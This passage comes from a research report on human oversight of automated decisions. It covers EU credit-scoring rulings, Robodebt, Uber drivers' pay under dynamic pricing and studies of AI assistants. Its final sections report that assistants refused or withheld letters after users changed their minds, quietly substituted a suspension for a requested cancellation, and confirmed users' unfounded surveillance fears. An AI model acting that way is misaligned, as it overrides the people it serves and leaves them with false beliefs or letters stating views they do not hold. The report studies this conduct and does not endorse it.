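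Courts would also need to decide what evidence shows that someone draws strongly on a score. In SCHUFA's case, the EU Court of Justice relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. This is strong evidence when the lender knows little else about the applicant. But Lee and colleagues' trial shows that decisions can closely match a score that hardly influences them. A lender might refuse people with low scores because it has seen the same unpaid debts that SCHUFA saw. To tell whether the score influenced the lender, a court would ideally know what the lender would have done with a different score, but court files seldom show this.

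A court ruling can settle what the law means and who has duties under it, including in future cases, but it cannot establish how often lenders defer to scores. The Court of Justice does not investigate this itself and relies on the facts found by the national court that referred the question.

#### Dun & Bradstreet and the right to an explanation

The court addressed explanations again in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her finances as inadequate. The GDPR entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the parties disagreed about what that meant.

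The court held that the agency must explain to the customer, in a way she can understand, how it actually used her personal data to reach the result. A complicated formula is not enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed if the agency had recorded a higher income. An agency that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

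Such an explanation could help a rejected job applicant discover, for example, that the software had missed three years of work experience. Like the recourse that Ji criticises, it would be less helpful to someone whose record is correct but who thinks the criterion is unfair.

#### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, even if a person always makes the final decision. By contrast, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions depend on whether a person took part in a particular decision. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on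 it.

These duties address part of Green's criticism by placing responsibility on suppliers and employers as well as on the overseer. But making overseers aware of overreliance, as the Act requires, does not prevent it, and Article 14 does not explicitly require testing whether they catch errors in practice. An employer could train the recruiter and give her full authority without finding out whether she notices bad rankings.

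Article 14 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems such as recruitment and credit-scoring software, and a year later to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The new dates replace the old ones once both institutions formally adopt the change. The Commission has also proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR to make clear that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it.

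### Robodebt and the removal of human review

In its Robodebt scheme, the Australian government removed human checks from a process that depended on them. From 2015, it used the scheme to look for people who had been overpaid welfare. The software, much simpler than a modern AI system, compared the income people had reported every two weeks with their annual income in tax records. If the figures did not match and the person did not supply other evidence, the software spread the annual income evenly across the year.

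Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claimed benefits. Her annual income was A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The calculation would assign A$1,000 of income to each fortnight for which she had truthfully reported none, and the government would demand some of her benefits back.

Before Robodebt, compliance officers investigated such mismatches and could ask an employer for payroll records. The scheme largely removed that work and left people to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips several years old. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

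The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Because the inquiry could compel witnesses and obtain internal documents, it could reconstruct how officials had designed the scheme and who had known about its faults. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law, a warning that a field trial or a study of override rates would not have uncovered.

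The Robodebt inquiry started with a known failure, so it cannot show how often automated decisions go wrong without human review. It also does not prove that a reviewer at the end of the process would have prevented the harm. An official who only checked the arithmetic would have approved the debts, since the software usually divided the income correctly. The reviewer would have needed the payroll records and the authority to say that the method was wrong.

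The inquiry called for a clear way for people to seek review of automated government decisions, plain explanations of how those decisions work, and independent experts who can examine the underlying rules. Institutional checks can also fail. The inquiry found that government departments had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, during its 2017 investigation of the scheme.

Some human reviewers found the scheme's central fault while it was running. Several people appealed to a tribunal, whose members ruled that averaged income was not enough to prove a debt. The government did not challenge those rulings in a higher court. It applied them only to the people who had appealed and kept using the same calculation against everyone else.

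## Field studies of work assigned and paid by algorithm

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, price and monitor work and to discipline workers. Caseworkers and judges use software to make decisions about other people, whereas workers who get their jobs through an app are the subject of the software's decisions. Ride-hailing companies such as Uber have managed drivers this way for more than a decade, so researchers have probably observed this coordinating role longer than any other. Drivers may depend on the system for their income for years, unlike the players in an hour-long trading game.

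### One ride, step by step

Suppose a driver in London opens the Uber app on a Friday evening. He chose to work that evening and can log off when he likes. The table shows how much he can affect his next job.

| Step | What the driver can affect | What he cannot affect |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | When he logs in and where he waits | Which passengers the software offers him, and how many other drivers are waiting |
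| Offer | Whether he accepts | How long he has to decide |
| Information | What he learns from experience and from other drivers | What the app shows him |
| Pay | Which of the offers he takes | The passenger's fare and his share of it |
| Rating | How he drives and treats the passenger | Traffic, the passenger's mood and the score that Uber considers too low |
| Deactivation | Whether he appeals | The rules for blocking his account |

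When researchers first studied Uber's app in the mid-2010s, drivers had about 15 seconds to accept an offer and could not see the passenger's destination. Uber has since begun to show the destination and the driver's pay in many places, so drivers can make a better-informed choice. But they still have to decide quickly, without knowing what the next offer will be.

Refusing an offer may also have consequences that drivers cannot see. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) quotes a driver in the United Kingdom on how it felt when offers stopped after two refusals: "Oh I'd better accept whether it suits me or not." The refusals may not have been the cause, since offers also stop when few people want a ride. But Uber does not publish its matching rules, so drivers cannot easily check, and merely suspecting that refusals reduce their offers can make them accept.

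Drivers can lose all their income if the company deactivates their account. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. The company later cleared nearly half of those workers of wrongdoing, or roughly one in seven of everyone surveyed. Workers may not always know, however, whether software or a person blocked them. In Human Rights Watch's research across a dozen countries, drivers also said they had accepted rides they thought unsafe because refusing could hurt their ratings.

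### Why drivers can feel in control

In *Working with Machines* (2015), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues interviewed 21 Uber and Lyft drivers and 12 passengers, and read drivers' posts in online forums. The companies told drivers little about how the software assigned rides, so drivers compared experiences online and worked out explanations together. Some switched the app off while driving through areas where they did not want to pick anyone up.

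*Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (Rosenblat and Stark, 2016) draws on nine months of studying Uber drivers' forums and interviewing drivers. It argues that Uber described drivers as independent but controlled them indirectly, largely by having information they lacked. The forum posts and interviews are better evidence of what drivers experienced and believed than of how the software worked. Forums may also attract drivers who are unusually frustrated or unusually keen to get around the system.

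Many drivers nevertheless like the work. In *The Making of the Good Bad Job*, Cameron (2024) tried to explain why, using seven years of research on ride-hailing. The software splits the job into small pieces, most with a narrow choice, such as whether to take a ride or move to a busier area. Cameron found that drivers used "engagement" tactics, in which they generally followed the software's prompts, and "deviance" tactics, in which they tried to manipulate it, for example by declining several rides in a row, hoping to raise fares.

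These tactics are near opposites, but both made drivers feel like skilful agents and kept them working in ways that served the company. Knowledge at Wharton's *Is Algorithmic Management Too Controlling* explains that keeping drivers online is one of a ride-hailing company's main aims. A driver trying to outwit the app is still available for rides. The laboratory experiments suggest one reason why these tactics might feel like control. People supervising a simulated aircraft felt more responsible for a manoeuvre when they had carried out more of its steps, and drivers also carry out many steps.

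*Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy* (2026) takes a different view. Burawoy, a sociologist, described how American factory workers in the 1970s came to consent to their own hard work. The paper argues that AI at work generally does not produce this kind of consent and relies more on surveillance and opaque decisions. Each account could be true of different drivers, or of the same driver at different times. Drivers who hate the job are also more likely to leave it, so a study of current drivers may find more consent than there was among everyone who tried the job.

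Drivers' sense of control is at least partly accurate, because they can choose their hours and most employees cannot. In *The Value of Flexible Work*, Chen, Chevalier and colleagues (2019) used records of when Uber drivers chose to work to estimate that drivers gained more than twice as much from the arrangement as they would have from a less flexible one. Some of the researchers had worked for Uber, but the result is plausible for a parent who can only drive during school hours. It is less informative about drivers who need to work sixty hours a week whatever the app offers.

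### What drivers' own records show about pay

The value of choosing one's own hours depends on what an hour pays. Uber used to charge British passengers by distance and time and keep a fixed share of the fare, at first 20% and later 25%. In 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing, in which software calculates the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using factors that Uber only partly discloses. The app does not show drivers what the passenger paid, and Uber forbids them to ask.

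European and British data-protection law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Binns and colleagues worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that requests this data on drivers' behalf. They analysed more than 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers between 2016 and 2024. The table gives drivers' average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, before they paid for fuel, insurance and maintenance.

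| Hours counted | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All time available for work | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Only time driving to or carrying a passenger | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Uber pays only for the hours in the second row. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld a ruling that drivers are also working while they wait for an offer, which supports counting hours as the first row does. Dividing the first row by the second suggests that drivers were busy for about 60% of their available time before the change and 53% after it. On these averages, longer waits account for roughly four-fifths of the fall in hourly pay. Drivers can decide where to wait, but they can't control how many others are waiting. Uber can add drivers without paying for the extra idle time that results.

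Uber says that its cut has remained stable, and its average share per trip was still 25%. But the median rose to 29%, and on some trips Uber kept more than half the fare. The average percentage can also stay the same while Uber keeps a larger share of the total money. Suppose one passenger pays £10 and the driver gets all of it, while another pays £40 and the driver gets £20. Uber's shares are 0% and 50%, which average 25%, but it has kept £20 of the £50 paid, or 40%.

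In the drivers' records, Uber tended to take a larger share of higher fares. The amount it kept per hour of driving rose 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70. Those figures do not subtract Uber's other costs or appear to be adjusted for inflation, and the earlier period includes the pandemic, so the rise in profit may have been much smaller. Drivers also earned less per minute on trips with higher fares, so a driver who sensibly looked for expensive rides could end up worse off.

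Of the 114 drivers whose records covered both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Some drivers had expected experienced colleagues who turned down bad offers to do better. There is little evidence for this in the data, since drivers whose pay held up tended to accept slightly more offers than the others.

Binns and colleagues also tested whether past experience still helped to predict pay. They trained a statistical model on one year's trips and used it to predict pay in a later year. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a score below 0 means worse than guessing the average. The model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 for 2022, but the model trained on 2022 scored −54 for 2023. Oddly, a model trained on 2017 still scored 0.79 for 2023, so the test may exaggerate how much the change reduced the value of old knowledge. The model trained on 2023 scored 0.89 for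 2024, which suggests that drivers could learn the new pattern, at least until Uber changed it again.

The study cannot show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. Passenger demand and the number of drivers were also changing, and drivers in the study complained about the many new recruits. The 258 volunteers are also a tiny share of the country's roughly 100,000 Uber drivers, and people who sign up with a workers' organisation may be the most dissatisfied. The evidence on how Uber divided each fare is stronger, because it comes from the company's own records and does not depend on explaining why pay fell.

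### Workarounds and collective tactics

Individual workarounds show that drivers still act for their own reasons, but companies can often block these workarounds. Some Uber drivers asked passengers what they had paid, until the company banned the practice. One learned that a passenger had paid £64 for a ride that earned the driver £32, but could not tell from a single trip whether Uber divided most fares the same way.

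Drivers who pooled their data learned something none of them could have found out alone. They also helped decide what the researchers should measure, including pay for time spent waiting. Binns and colleagues mention a similar tool, the Shipt Calculator, which delivery workers in the United States used to share and compare their pay. But workers who rely on a company's records can analyse only what the company hands over. Uber's data, for example, omitted passengers' fares for a year from February 2022, apparently because of a change in its systems.

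Knowing more about pay also does not give drivers the power to change it. One driver said they had all agreed to dynamic pricing "because we do not have any other option". Someone who accepts new terms to avoid losing their account has consented only in a weak sense, and most philosophers would not count this as endorsing the terms.

Collective action can change the terms of work, but software can also penalise it. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a 2020 case in which a court in Bologna ruled against the delivery company Deliveroo, whose system gave riders less access to shifts if they had missed work, even because of illness or a strike. A human manager might have distinguished a striking rider from an unreliable one, but the software treated both absences alike, so it penalised strikers whether or not anyone at Deliveroo had intended that.

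### When nobody can grant an exception

Cameron drove part-time for three years and, according to Knowledge at Wharton, never spoke to anyone at Uber. Most workplaces still have human managers, but software can change what they do. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 people in the United States who regularly used AI or other decision software at work. In five cases the software acted as a manager, scheduling shifts, allocating resources or making recommendations that staff had to justify rejecting.

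Two of the five workers were employed by a chain where software assigned people to stations. One called it "like a new manager" and said that a person now came in once a week to check that staff were following the system. The other said the crew followed it for a while after each visit and then went back to what they preferred. This worker also wondered why the same colleague was always at the bar. The software may have put the fastest person there, but the crew could not find out, and an explanation of one day's assignment would not have accounted for the pattern.

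Workers had previously been able to ask managers and colleagues questions, learn from them and negotiate exceptions with them. These conversations became less common when the software took over part of the coordination. Lee, Lee and Mutlu describe the result as coordination turning into compliance. For example, if a crew member with a sore wrist wanted to swap stations for a day, a manager could agree on the spot and ask a colleague to help. Someone who visited weekly to check compliance would see only that two people were in the wrong place.

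The same change can happen in professional work. A recruiting director said that the AI's recommendation had become the starting point, and that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". The recruiter with her list of ten may be allowed to look beyond it but rarely do so, if she has to explain her choice to her team only when she ignores the list.

There is also a case for compliance. A supply-chain analyst complained that when people ignore the system, "it breaks everything for everyone else". Making an exception for one worker can mean a longer shift for another, and a manager who grants exceptions may favour friends. Software that applies the same rule to everyone could be fairer. But workers can accept a rule for these reasons only if they know what it is and can object when it doesn't suit their situation.

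Bank staff in the study had a related problem, although the software made decisions about their customers rather than about them. They had to explain loan refusals that they had not made and often could not understand. Some knew that a customer's bankruptcy had followed a medical or insurance problem or a natural disaster, but they had few ways to add this to the case. Staff could talk to customers but could not grant them exceptions.

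Interviews with five people cannot show how common this is. The software managers were all in one group of jobs and the loan systems were all in banking, so the interviews cannot separate the effects of the software's role from those of the industry. They also rely on workers' memories of how things used to be. The finding is most useful as a description of how people can lose control, which a survey or workplace experiment could test on a much larger group.

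### Rulings on Uber and Ola

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers for Uber and another ride-hailing company, Ola. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the decisions to deactivate drivers it accused of fraud. The court found that in several cases the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic, so the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions applied. It also ordered both companies to tell the drivers more about automated decisions that affected their work and pay.

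A regulator can act for many drivers at once. In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated deactivations. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French authority that worked on the case, says that no human took part in the decisions. Uber's software had suspended drivers temporarily when it flagged possible fraud, and temporarily or permanently when passengers rated them poorly. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* dates the suspensions to between 2018 and 2022. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that Uber will appeal.

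The fine is large enough for other companies to notice, but it came six years after more than 170 drivers complained through a French human-rights organisation. A driver whose account Uber wrongly blocked in 2020 needed someone to look at the case that week. Cameron therefore argues, in the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, for an appeals process inside the company and against letting an algorithm fire people for missing a quota.

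### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, presumes that people who work through apps are employees if the platform controls their work, unless the company proves otherwise. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems monitor and evaluate them, and only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss someone. Workers can contest other significant decisions and have a person review them. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before changing these systems and give workers a private channel to talk to one another.

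These rights most help drivers who face deactivation or want to know how the company uses ratings. They do not let drivers set fares, but consultation gives drivers collectively a chance to object before a change such as dynamic pricing. The requirement for a human decision on deactivation will give drivers little protection if the staff's role is as symbolic as it was in the Amsterdam case.

Employee status could change pay more than any explanation would. If a platform owed drivers the minimum wage while they waited, idle drivers would cost it money, so it might restrict when drivers could log in to avoid having too many on the road. That would take away some of the flexibility that many drivers value. Some might welcome the exchange, since one driver in the Oxford-led study suggested that Uber should advise people which hours to work, but a student who drives for two hours between lectures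 might not.

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia put the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, published by the Hungarian outlet 444. Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Simet and Bacciarelli found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft by the start of December. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*, adds that unions fear some governments will use implementation to weaken existing labour law.

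The delay matters because workers generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their country has passed a law to implement it. Until then, most of the roughly 43 million people who work through platforms in the European Union will have to rely on the GDPR and whatever protection national law already gives them.

### The International Labour Organization's convention

The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted the first international treaty on platform work on 12 June 2026. The *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers self-employed workers as well as employees. Platforms must tell workers beforehand if automated systems will monitor them, evaluate them or make decisions about their work. Workers can ask for a written explanation of significant decisions that harm them, and for a review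 if a platform withholds their pay or deactivates their account.

The convention gives drivers weaker protection against dismissal than the directive does. It allows software to deactivate a driver and requires a review only if the driver asks for one. The review must have "appropriate human involvement", which each country can define. Bot Populi, a publication on digital justice, points out that platforms need not reveal their systems' goals or the categories of data those systems use. A company could therefore comply by telling drivers what they already know, that an algorithm allocates rides.

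The ILO convention on platform work will come into force a year after two countries ratify it, and will bind only the countries that ratify it. The United States, where Uber has its headquarters, voted against it, according to Littler's *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*. The convention may matter most in countries that have no rules on platform work and need a model for writing them.

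### How far the findings apply to other work

Researchers know much less about algorithmic management outside platforms. *Algorithmic Management* notes that most field research in conventional workplaces has taken place in warehouses, with a few studies of factories and shops. It also cites a useful division into three levels. At the "conditional" level, the system calls on human managers to step in. At the "high" level, it runs without needing them, and at the "full" level, they cannot intervene. An employer could install the same scheduling program at any of these levels, so the software alone does not determine how much control a company's staff have.

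The Uber pay figures probably do not transfer to a hospital or an office, where salaries also cover quiet hours. Employees there cannot log off when they dislike an assignment, so they may have less day-to-day freedom than a driver, even though their income is safer. The reasons drivers gave for obeying the software seem to apply more widely. People may hesitate to refuse a bad shift if they do not know how the system allocates good ones, and they will probably follow its recommendations more often if they must justify each departure.

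The ride-hailing app gives drivers few ways to explain themselves, a limitation that more recent AI systems could remove. A worker could at least tell a conversational scheduling system about a sore wrist. But this would help little unless the employer had also authorized the system, or a person overseeing it, to change the schedule.

The law has not kept up with the spread of these systems beyond platforms. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* argues that other workers face these risks too, but that the new protections mostly cover platform work. The GDPR applies to both groups, but in a country that has implemented the EU's Platform Work Directive, a courier who collects a meal can have stronger rights to challenge an algorithm's decisions than the cook whose shifts are set by one.

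## Conversation records and behavioural tests of AI assistants

Ride-hailing records show what the software offered drivers and what it paid them, but very little of what the drivers thought. Chatbot conversations show more of what users think, because people often explain what they want and sometimes come back to say how it went. Researchers can search these conversations for signs that people are losing control. They can also send test messages to an AI model and see how it responds.

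In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched about 1.5 million conversations people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025.

### Beliefs, values and actions

The study defines people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. The word "situationally" indicates that the definition excludes how much freedom people's circumstances give them. A prisoner, for example, has few options but can still understand his position and act on his own values.

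Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might lead her to believe that the site is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. She might instead know the facts but give way, without noticing, to pressure to rank economic needs above protecting nature. Or she might know about the forest and value it, but ask the AI to draft her public comment because she is short of time, and the draft might misstate her position. In this last case she could still have written an accurate comment herself, but the one she submitted expresses a view she does not hold.

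Under this definition, losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the skill helps people see clearly, judge or act on their values. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no worse off. The definition also leaves out people's influence over institutions, which is the subject of arguments about gradual disempowerment.

### How often Claude's conversations carried a risk

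A transcript seldom shows a person's values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this potential with a doctor's power over a patient. The patient depends on the doctor for prescriptions and for an explanation of the illness, but this dependence does harm only if the doctor fails to act in what the patient considers their own best interests. They counted harm as realised only when the conversation contained signs of it, such as a user regretting a message or acting on a false belief.

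One Claude model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Severe cases included an AI confirming a delusion and a user handing over many decisions in different parts of life. Software then grouped similar conversations and summarised them, so researchers did not have to read people's private messages. The table combines the rates in Anthropic's summary of the study with the paper's figures for realised harm.

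| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Signs of realised harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Distorted beliefs were the most common severe risk, while distorted actions were the most common risk at the mild and moderate levels. Many more people occasionally let Claude make a significant decision for them than let it control their lives.

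The rates varied widely by subject. Between 8% and 10% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with about 5–6% of those about health or about society and culture, and less than 1% of those about software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations. The low overall rates are therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone asking whether to leave their partner.

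When Claude distorted users' beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing with something they already suspected, and seldom by inventing facts. It told some people who thought they were under surveillance that this was "CONFIRMED". In conversations about what to do, it wrote complete romantic messages with emojis and advised users to wait three or four hours before sending them. Some users who sent such messages wrote "It wasn't me" and regretted sending them.

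Users usually asked for these answers and rarely objected to them. Anthropic describes this as people voluntarily giving up their agency. But the risk was higher among users who seemed to be in distress, and about one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. A person in a crisis may ask for instructions while having little ability to choose freely.

The rates are approximate. The classifier came within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale more than 95% of the time, but an error of one level can mean calling a moderate case severe. A low error rate can still distort the figures for rare categories. If the classifier wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe for distorted beliefs, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the cases it labelled severe. Sharma and colleagues consider their figures for realised harm a likely minimum, since people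 may never tell Claude that its advice turned out badly. That is plausible, but false alarms would raise the figures.

### Why the measured risk rose

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers studied longer-term changes using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

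The rise began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But it continued for several months, and a new model alone would more likely have caused a sudden jump. People also talked more about high-risk subjects, but the rates rose within those subjects too. Users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles with Claude, or more vulnerable people may have begun to rate their conversations.

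Improvements in the AI could even have caused the increase. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, 500 of them because Claude failed at a task, and 20 of the other 500 are potentially disempowering. The rate is 2%. If a better model cuts the rated failures to 100, users rate only 600 conversations, and the same 20 make up 3.3% of them. The measured rate rises by two-thirds although no more people are at risk.

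### Approval now and regret later

Users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential than to conversations in general. This matters because companies use people's judgements about which answers they prefer to train AI models. They train a "preference model" to predict those judgements, then reward the assistant for answers that the preference model scores highly. Someone who asks whether their partner is a narcissist may be more pleased to hear "yes, you deserve better" than to be asked what happened. Training on that reaction would make the first answer more common, even if the person would have preferred the second a month later.

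Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers. Claude wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and those the preference model scored highest were about as disempowering as the rest. The preference model apparently did not push Claude towards such answers, but it did little to steer it away from them. The evidence is limited because another Claude model judged the answers, and its verdict could change if an answer included a phrase such as "but you know best".

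The high ratings may also mean that people sometimes want to defer. Someone worn out by a dispute with a landlord may be glad to have an AI write the letter and never regret it. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference is disempowering only when it leads people to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that go against their values.

Users gave below-average ratings when the conversation showed that their value judgements or actions had actually been distorted. This is weaker evidence that they changed their minds than it seems, because the researchers often identified these cases by users' expressions of regret, and people who regret following advice will naturally rate it poorly. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, which is more worrying, since they apparently had not noticed anything wrong. Asking the same people again some weeks later would be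 a better way to tell welcome help from harmful deference.

### Approving and interrupting AI agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines logs from Claude Code, the agent that analysts used in the coin-flip trial. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on automatic approval for all actions. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

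Fewer approvals do not necessarily mean less supervision, because clicking "approve" is a weak form of supervision. Users approve 93% of an agent's requests for permission, according to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*. This could mean that the requests are nearly always sensible or that people have stopped reading them. The software developer Simon Willison argues that "confirmation fatigue" makes constant requests for approval unsafe. Users can instead watch the agent's progress and stop it when something goes wrong.

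The rise in interruptions fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Users who approve each step can reject a bad one when the agent asks, so they have less need to interrupt. The increase may therefore reflect a change in when people correct the agent rather than how often. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users did not interrupt in 91% of turns, and the logs don't record whether they were watching during those turns.

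The agent also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. This returns the decision to the user, although the coin-flip trial showed how much an agent can influence such a choice by stating a preference.

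Anthropic also looked at individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. People seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where mistakes may be harder to spot. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared to be irreversible. However, nearly half of all actions were in software engineering, where people can usually test a change and undo it, so the irreversible share could be higher in other kinds of work.

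### Six tests of an assistant's behaviour

Usage records show what people and an AI do together. To isolate the AI's part, *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models from five companies on the same 3,000 messages. An AI model wrote the messages as imaginary users, with 500 to test each of six behaviours that the researchers believe support human agency.

| Behaviour | What the imaginary user writes | Average score | Differences between models |
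|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | A request that leaves out crucial information | 24% | Four of the newest scored 62–81%; 12 older ones scored below 10% |
| Avoid value manipulation | A choice between an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, and an ordinary benefit, such as money | 42% | Meta 56%, Anthropic 25% |
| Correct misinformation | A paragraph containing one false statement | 40% | xAI scored highest, at 51% |
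| Defer important decisions | A request to make a major life decision, which the user will follow | 39% | Anthropic 60%, xAI 18% |
| Encourage learning | A request for guidance without the answer | 34% | Anthropic's best model 62%, OpenAI's best 43% |
| Maintain social boundaries | A proposal that the AI become, say, a partner or financial adviser | 33% | Claude 3.5 models 89–94%, Claude 4 models 12–24% |

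In the table, "defer" means that the assistant leaves the decision to the user, not that the user defers to the assistant.

Another AI model, OpenAI's o3, scored each answer by starting at ten points and subtracting points for each listed fault it found. In one test, a student wanted help working out why a statistical measure kept falling, but asked not to be told the explanation directly. One assistant explained it anyway. It lost seven points for giving the answer, five for leaving the student nothing to work out, four for asking no guiding questions and two for suggesting no further learning. These deductions total 18, so it scored zero, the minimum. Another assistant scored ten after asking the student what the measure was for and suggesting an experiment.

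The list of faults makes the scoring consistent, but it also builds in the researchers' idea of agency. They asked 468 people to rate 900 of the answers. o3's scores matched people's average rating more closely than individual raters matched the average of the others. Agreement was 0.58 for o3 and 0.32 for individual raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But people disagreed so much about these answers that the average may not be a very meaningful standard.

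Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, perhaps because they were more likely to push back. Pushing back raises a model's score when a user asks it to decide whether they should quit their job, but lowers it when a user wants to choose a job because its title is a palindrome. xAI's models showed roughly the opposite pattern, doing well where following instructions helped and worst where the test required resistance. An overall score hides this conflict between tests, and Sturgeon and colleagues warn against using the benchmark to rank models. The test of important decisions also penalises an assistant for doing what the user asked, although knowingly delegating a decision can be reasonable.

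Anthropic's scores for social boundaries fell substantially, so newer models do not necessarily do better on these tests. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not describe current assistants.

### Changing one's mind

HumanAgencyBench tests replies to a single message. *When History Overrides Intent* tested what an assistant does when its user changes direction after a long conversation. Six models each spent ten rounds discussing with a simulated executive whether removing an employee called Alex had been right. The executive then asked for a letter that went against the direction of the discussion, such as an offer to reinstate Alex.

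Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the letter in four of 45 conversations, and GPT-5.5 wrote it in all 45. The other four models fell in between. Five of the models also received the requests without any earlier conversation and complied all 130 times, so the earlier conversation seems to have caused the resistance. When models resisted, they most often questioned the decision or asked what had changed before they would write anything. Of the 197 letters the models wrote, 71 contained changes nobody had asked for, usually apologies or softer wording.

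The models did worse when a simulated founder talked through taking a company public and then decided to keep it private. Of 90 replies, only nine faithfully announced that decision, 45 withheld the letter, and 36 announced a pause or delay instead.

An experiment with 360 people tested whether users would send a letter that did not match their decision. Participants managed an imaginary $10,000 investment and worked with a scripted assistant on a letter encouraging others to invest. After the lead investor pulled out most of its money, participants chose to withdraw and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. When it complied, 88% sent the letter. When it openly questioned or resisted the decision, between 47% and 60% sent a letter, and every letter sent announced the cancellation. When it quietly wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, 87% sent a letter, but only 12% sent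 a cancellation. Participants did not see this assistant as questioning their decision any more than the one that complied.

Some of them may have been happy with a suspension. Even among participants with the compliant assistant, 43% later said a suspension was what they wanted in the end. The clearest failures involve 11 of the 60 people who received the altered letter, who sent it but still said they wanted to cancel. They resemble the woman whose public comment misstated her view of the forest. Participants could ask for changes to the letter but could not edit it themselves, and they may have read it less carefully than they would in real life because no real money was at stake.

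Asking permission also has drawbacks. When the assistant first asked whether participants wanted to hear its view, only 61% went on to send the letter. Some may have been right to think again, but an assistant that asked this about every email would be exhausting.

An assistant can weaken people's control by agreeing with them too readily, as Claude did with users who suspected a conspiracy, or by holding them to what they said earlier. Training it to push back more might reduce the first problem but make the second worse.

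### Human agency in OpenAI's Model Spec
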